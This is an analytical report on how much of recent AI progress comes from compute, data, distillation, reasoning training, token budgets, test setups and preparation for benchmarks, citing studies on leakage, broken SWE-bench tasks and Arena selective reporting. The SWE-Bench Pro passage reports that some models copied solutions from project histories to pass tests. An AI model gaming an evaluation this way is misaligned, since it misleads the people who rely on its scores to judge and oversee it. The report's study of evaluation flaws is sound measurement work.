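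The estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from recipes may be too low. Patel and Han say that many changes to models were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, or run out of memory or communication bandwidth between chips. Better normalisation and faster attention methods deal with these problems but save few operations in a small run that would have worked anyway. The comparison also leaves out the gain from the switch to transformers, because it starts with GPT-2, and the gain from Chinchilla's rule, because it uses the best model size for every recipe.

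### Distillation and synthetic data as hidden compute

Developers can avoid training on the same good text repeatedly by having a language model rewrite it or produce more. This can greatly reduce the compute used to train a new model, but part of the saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

The effect is clearest in distillation, where a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible words. If the teacher gives word i the probability tᵢ and the student gives it sᵢ, training reduces −Σ tᵢ ln sᵢ. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful …", Google's BERT model gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to words like "future" and "story". These probabilities show the student how plausible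 each alternative is, which a single correct answer would not.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) used distillation to reduce BERT from 110 million parameters to 66 million. The smaller model scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, which was 97% of BERT's score of 79.5.

Ho's article in Epoch AI's newsletter adds that DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. That figure appears to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with much more training. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They give no figure for BERT, but they report that RoBERTa took 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours, and DistilBERT used 2.9% of that. The reduction relative to BERT itself was probably much smaller.

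Neither comparison includes the teacher model, BERT. DistilBERT depended on BERT even before its own training began, because Sanh and colleagues took its starting weights from every second layer of the trained BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points.

A fuller calculation would divide the old method's compute by everything the new model needed:

gain = C_old / (C_student + C_data + C_teacher/K)

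Here C_data is the compute the teacher uses to produce training material, and K is the number of students that share the teacher. Suppose that the old method and the teacher each take 100 units of compute, the student takes 3, and C_data is negligible. Counting only the student gives a gain of 33. If the teacher has just one student, counting both gives a gain of 0.97, because together they use slightly more compute than the old method. With ten students, the gain is 7.7.

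C_data, the compute used to produce training data, is not always negligible. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. A teacher model with three times as many parameters as its student therefore uses about as much compute to generate a text as the student uses to train on it once.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* also finds in experiments that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when a teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. If a developer must first train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better.

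Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model depends on the question. A company that already has a large model can ignore what it spent on that model when working out the cost of a smaller one. But researchers estimating how much compute the field needed to reach a certain score should include the teacher. Ho points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best model available. It therefore explains catch-up progress better than new records, though Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a frontier model in its time, from GPT-4.5.

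Hidden compute probably does not fully explain rapid software progress. Ho notes that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### Bought data and reinforcement-learning environments

Spending on data has grown since Millidge wrote. Mercor, a company founded in 2023, pays doctors, lawyers, researchers and other experts to produce training material and assess models' answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to Qiezi (2026), *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese article based on a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. In November, its chief executive announced that Mercor had raised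 $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulations where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website, with a program that checks whether the model ordered the right item. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* explains that building these copies takes a lot of routine programming, so AI companies often leave it to contractors. Mercor entered this business in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a start-up that makes environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

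AI companies evidently expect the data they buy to improve their models, but these purchases don't show how much of the progress comes from that data. The sums are also modest compared with spending on compute. In early 2026, Mercor's revenue from all its customers was running at about $1.2 billion a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on research compute alone in 2025. However, Mercor is only one of several suppliers, and Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments.

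Spending on contractors also leaves out the work that produced the gains in Patel and Han's experiment. The newer corpora came from better ways of selecting public web text, which took researchers' time and compute but required no expert to write new material. A company could therefore make rapid progress on data while buying very little of it. It could also buy expensive expert examples that add little to what a model has already learned.

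Environments make it harder to separate data from methods. Their tasks and checks are a kind of training data, but they help only if the reinforcement-learning method can turn rewards into better behaviour and the model is good enough to succeed at some of the tasks. Patel and Han's experiment cannot show how much credit each deserves, because it covered only pre-training.

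## The case that reasoning training and computing at test time now lead

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, beat GPT-4o by 23 points on GPQA Diamond. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI think o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so that explains very little of the gain. OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in writing and let it write much more before answering. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain came from this training and how much from the extra writing.

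### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a pre-trained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and every attempt earns a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues use as their starting point in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the training program compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same problem:

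advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

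If attempts that include checking or a second approach succeed more often, training makes those steps more common, so nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before a solution of at most 2,048 tokens.

### How much pre-training would match o1

In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They read this compute-equivalent gain off an S-curve fitted to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. The estimated gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond and around tenfold or more on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

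The conversion is sensitive to the slope of the curve. In the Vals AI scores, o1 is 1.27 higher than GPT-4o in log-odds after correction for guessing, so a ninefold gain implies a slope of about 1.3 per tenfold increase in compute. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, the same difference would imply a 40-fold gain. Epoch AI also warns that the method may underestimate the gain. OpenAI's later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so attributing all of their improvement to compute makes the fitted curve too steep.

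Few other models allow this comparison. Ho and Berg tried it on two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Their estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central value of about 10-fold. DeepSeek's V3 is a poor baseline for R1 because DeepSeek had partly distilled an earlier version of R1 into it, so V3 had already benefited from reasoning training.

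A tenfold gain is about as large as the 9.6-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer. But post-training had already produced large gains. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that additions such as tools and better prompting gave roughly 5- to 30-fold gains, often on a narrow set of tasks.

Reasoning helps on a wider range of tests. Reasoning models did essentially no better than their counterparts on only about 10% of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare them, and they scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. The exceptions include GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best where answers are easy to check, since a program can grade a number more reliably than a story. That can't be the whole explanation, because some reasoning models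 also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended, creative answers. But most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the gain on other work.

### Better training or longer answers?

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which gives a rough way to separate the effects of training and longer answers. Ho and Berg found that without extended thinking, the model kept about half of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured in powers of ten of compute. They therefore credited the two causes about equally. For a tenfold gain, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

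However, even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. The half credited to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that most future gains from this kind of training will require models to write more reasoning. Ord also used Epoch AI's data to compare the two Claude models at equal length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Extending that line down to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer length shows what the newer model would have scored with equally short answers. Ord credits training with any lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that length, and longer answers with the rest:

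| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | From training, at equal length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares depend on adding training first and longer answers second. Reversing the order would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when it writes as much as its successor, which is missing from the data. If it would have gained nothing from the extra tokens because it had never learned to use them, training would be worth 6 points on MATH Level 5 with short answers and all 34 with long ones. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, would then give training 20 points and longer answers 14. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have made some use of the extra tokens, training's share would be smaller.

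Ord's figures are still the right measure of what a developer gains without paying for longer answers, which was only 4 to 9 points on these tests.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord estimates from benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning compute. DeepSeek, for instance, used about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Increasing that 10,000 times would take 375 times the pre-training compute.

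Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning often looks like the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. A fixed exchange rate between reinforcement learning compute and inference compute would miss that benefit.

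Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The share solved, R, followed an S-curve in training compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, increasing compute tenfold from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 91%. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The return to extra compute therefore depends on where a developer is on the curve, which outsiders don't know for the leading models.

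More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while changes such as a different order of training problems mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better at small compute budgets can end up worse at large ones. With their final method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

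The size of the starting model mattered a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments in a later update, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pre-training a bigger model can therefore make reasoning training more effective, so both contribute to the gains.

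Predictions are much less certain for larger increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both fit the data almost perfectly. The straight line has no ceiling, so we cannot tell from a good fit whether a ceiling is near. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but they varied more for coding and planning. Developers make much larger increases than that. OpenAI increased compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

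### Token budgets

Inference compute also depends on when the people running the test stop a model that is still working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same software and the same large token budgets. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

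The researchers then compared scores at the usual budget for each benchmark with scores at their own limit:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
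| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because the budgets were already large. AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is small, and all six models stopped improving within it. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

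The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later changed its answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Second, the models were told which answers were wrong. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

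AISI's briefing also covers cybersecurity tasks. In March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. The July analysis looks at time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

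A tight token budget limits performance most on longer tasks because they need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, and one-hour tasks took millions. The number of tokens grew as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would allow tasks 20 to 70 times longer. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so many failures on long tasks must have had other causes.

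### Comparing model generations at a fixed budget

A fixed token budget can make progress look too slow when newer models are better at using extra tokens. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at fewer tokens than their successors, so a low limit understates the newer models' abilities more. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

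AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. Horizons would grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold, with the same models and tasks.

A small token budget can also make progress look faster than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. If an old model could solve a task with 2 million tokens and a new one needs only 500,000, a limit of 1 million makes the gain in efficiency look like a new ability. In their data, newer models also solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, even with the large budgets, so efficiency was only part of the improvement.

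Changing the token budget between model generations causes a different error. Testers of FrontierMath originally allowed 100,000 tokens, but 1 million later became common. Comparing an old model's score at the first limit with a new model's score at the second attributes the effect of the extra tokens to the new model. To avoid this, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all generations at the same series of budgets and reporting the whole curve.

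### The same model at 70% and 100%

The software around a model can change its score even when the model uses fewer tokens. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its maker, ARC Prize, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and has to keep its own notes.

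GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

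ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September 2026 it has reported both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one that keeps its reasoning. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives its standard score as 70.3%, and reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

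| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, but part of that gain comes from the change of setup. In the standard setup, the gain between the two models was 55 points. If the adapted setup would also have tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's official score, to about 23%, then averaging the results of changing the model first and changing the setup first attributes 66 of the 92 points to the new model and 26 to the setup. The change of setup still added more points than many new models do.

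The adapted setup can also hide progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra score almost the same on it because neither has room to improve, while the standard setup shows a gain of almost 8 points. The standard setup also has a different leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 81.2%.

ARC Prize's results for different reasoning settings show that switching reasoning off is a poor way to isolate the effect of training. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", but that run cost more than the one at high effort, so the model probably did much of its work elsewhere, for example in visible text. In the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little.

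### Missing figures on post-training

Developers have published very little about how much compute they use after pre-training. The main public figures are DeepSeek's share for R1-Zero and the rough growth factors from OpenAI and xAI. For most leading models, outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the developer used or which base model it started from. Ho and Berg could not tell whether OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o or on the later GPT-4.1. Mertens and colleagues fitted a line of score against total training compute, but nobody outside the companies has the data to fit a reliable one against post-training compute for frontier models.

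A developer could supply the missing evidence by saving versions of a single base model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, including none, and testing each version in the same setup at the same series of token budgets. The results would show how much reinforcement learning adds at each budget, and how well the base model uses a larger budget without it. Repeating the experiment with a larger base model would show whether pre-training still makes reasoning training more effective at the frontier.

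## The case that some of the gain is preparation for the test

Reasoning training uses the same kind of checkable problems as most benchmarks, so part of the rise in scores may come from preparing models for the tests. Four different things can change a score without a matching change in the ability behind it:

| Cause | Effect on the score | Effect on wider ability |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, or contamination: test questions or answers get into the training data | Raises it | Little or none, because the model recalls particular answers |
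| Training on the test task: developers train on other tasks of the same kind | Raises it | Varies. Practice in school mathematics helps with other mathematics, but practice in choosing between A, B, C and D helps with little else |
| Selective reporting: developers test many versions of a model and publish the best result | Raises it | None |
| Benchmark errors: the answer key is wrong, or the scoring program misjudges answers | Usually lowers it, but raises it if bad answers pass | None |

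Wrong answer keys and leaked questions distort measured progress only if they affect newer models more than older ones. A question with a wrong answer key holds down every model's score, so it creates no false progress. Leakage tends to grow, because more copies of a test appear online after it is published and newer models train on more recent web pages.

### Giving every model the same preparation

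In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of training on the test task, a practice they do not regard as cheating. For example, Alibaba included instruction data (requests paired with good answers) when it pre-trained Qwen 1.5. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by which mixes produced the best benchmark results.

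The researchers tested 56 base models, meaning models that developers had pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

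A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pre-training compute, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until compute passes a threshold, whose logarithm is c, and then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

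Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They trained each model on the material three times, which took very little compute compared with pre-training.

Older models often rose more than ten points from chance level, while newer ones gained little, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In a slightly more detailed version of the regression, the lead was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with a remaining lead of about 1 point on MMLU and 6 points on GSM8K, where up to a third of the original lead could still be real.

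A second experiment suggests that the newer models had mainly learned the format of the test. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) are usually scored by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, so the model never has to pick a letter. Newer models did no better than older ones on these tests. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models had a large lead, which disappeared after all the models had trained on multiple-choice questions.

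They also did the reverse with MMLU. When they scored it by the most probable continuation, the newer models lost their lead. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so leakage is an unlikely explanation. The newer models do not seem to know more facts than older models with the same compute.

### Harder benchmarks

The effect was smaller on some of the harder tests that Hugging Face adopted in June 2024:

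| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead removed by equal preparation | Is the remaining lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | nearly all | no |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | nearly all | no |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 40% | no |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | yes |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their training material suited the last two tests less well. Most of their practice questions had four options, for instance, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Alternatively, newer models may really have been better at difficult questions. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

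The GPQA result is weak evidence about why later models reached 95%. All 56 models in the comparison used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI found that most models below that level score near chance on GPQA Diamond.

### How preparation affects estimates of progress

Efficiency estimates based on benchmark scores count gains from test preparation as progress in methods or data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, separately for models from before and after November 2023. Giving all the models the same preparation shrank the area between the two curves by a factor of six.

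Preparation can also look like a large compute-equivalent gain. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP of pre-training. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, they did so from about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so by this measure the extra training had the same effect as a 17-fold increase in compute.

Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the two tests where preparation explained the least. They found shared efficiency gains of 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on MATH Level 5. Removing the portions attributed to preparation, 19% and 33% on a logarithmic scale, would reduce both gains to about fivefold. This correction is rough because the two studies cover different models and periods. It would be larger if the practice material was poorly matched to the tests.

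Test preparation could distort other estimates more. Anson Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, for example, relies on MMLU scores. GPT-3 came out years before developers began to mix test-like material into pre-training, so unfamiliarity with the format may explain part of the gap in scores.

Estimates of the gain from better training data have a similar problem. Patel and Han compared datasets mainly by the multiple-choice scores of models trained on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "high-quality" datasets do well partly because they contain more text that resembles the tests. The best DataComp-LM dataset, for example, consists of web pages chosen using a popular post-training dataset as the example of good text.

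The extra training can change comparisons between companies even more than the overall trend. Before it, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and Pythia, an older family of open models, scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. After it, all three families scored nearly the same at equal compute. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. Some of the "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues attribute to particular developers may therefore be better preparation for the test.

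Whether to subtract the gain from preparation depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who uses a model as released benefits from any useful preparation included in its training. A researcher measuring how much ability developers get from each unit of compute should compare models after equal preparation, since the older ones could have been given the same preparation with little extra compute.

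### Leaked answers and faulty tasks in SWE-bench

Leakage is easier to see in programming tests made from public code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that programmers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original fixes are online, along with discussions and release notes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description, so they must have seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. The audit shows that the models remember this material, but it does not measure how much their scores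 depend on it.

Tasks that a model could hardly solve without leaked information give a better clue to the size of the effect. In one, the hidden tests require a setting named "edit_only", which the problem description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the programmers had added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. If it solved all of them through leaked information, leakage added about 6 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so leakage of this size could account for a recent gain but only a small part of the total score. The effect could be larger if leaked fixes also helped with tasks that were solvable without them.

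OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a particular function name, and rejected other correct solutions. In other cases, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks have these faults, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 84%. The slowdown near 80% may therefore reflect the benchmark's limits more than the models'.

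OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found faults in 27.4% of them, and human reviewers found faults in 34.1%.

These figures imply that the leading model passed many broken tasks. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, a perfect score on the rest would give only 65.9%, so at least 14 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. The lower estimate gives at least 8 points. Some of these passes probably came from the 4–9% of tasks whose tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. A model could also pass by guessing an unstated requirement or recalling the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly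 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Still, broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. Even in the worst case, where the early model passed only sound tasks and the later model passed every broken one, the pass rate on sound tasks would have risen from 35% to 70%, based on the human reviewers' figure. Leaks could also have helped on sound tasks, but OpenAI found them to be much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

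Developers and testers can reduce leakage. Epoch AI, for example, makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can view its test logs, which keeps out programs that collect training text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Checks like this can catch copied questions, but they do not stop developers from training on new tasks of the same kind.

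### Choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

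Choosing the best of many noisy results inflates a score even if all the versions of a model are equally good. With 27 equally good versions and normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. If the true rating were 1,300 and the standard error 5 points, the highest score would be around 1,310. Testing the chosen version again with new votes would remove this bias. If the versions do differ, the developer may also find a better model, and that part of the gain is real.

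Singh and colleagues add that the model version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. A developer can also choose a test setup that favours its model. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of setup changed scores by tens of points.

Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is training on the test task, and it could make answers more useful as well as more popular with Arena's voters. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard.

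The study is good evidence that Arena rankings favoured some companies, but weaker evidence about progress over time. Selection makes progress look faster only if developers test more versions than before, or choose among them more aggressively. Selection also has less effect on benchmarks that outside organisations run on released models.

### Rebuilt tests and stable rankings

Researchers worried about overfitting to tests long before language models. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11–14 points lower on the new photographs, but the models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. In 2024, another team wrote GSM1k, a set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored noticeably lower on it, a sign that they had overfitted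 to the original, but the models again ranked in largely the same order.

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of equal preparation, writes in his 2025 essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another. Exact scores seldom do, even when the datasets are similar. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet designs on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the ranking stayed the same. But every model in that work learned from the same training images. Language models learn from different and often secret data, so Hardt thinks a weaker model can now rank higher because it has had more preparation for the test.

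Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model on each benchmark's own training set before testing it, then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs on average before the training and 88% after it.

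This result supports both sides of the argument. Unequal preparation clearly distorts rankings, but models also seem to have a broad ability that is easier to see when they are equally prepared. Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with training sets and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the result applies to frontier models.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. Hardt also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused public test sets in ways that statistical theory warned against and still made progress. Hardt proposes giving all models the same practice for the test, since nobody can reliably detect or forbid such practice.

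### The reply from unfamiliar tasks

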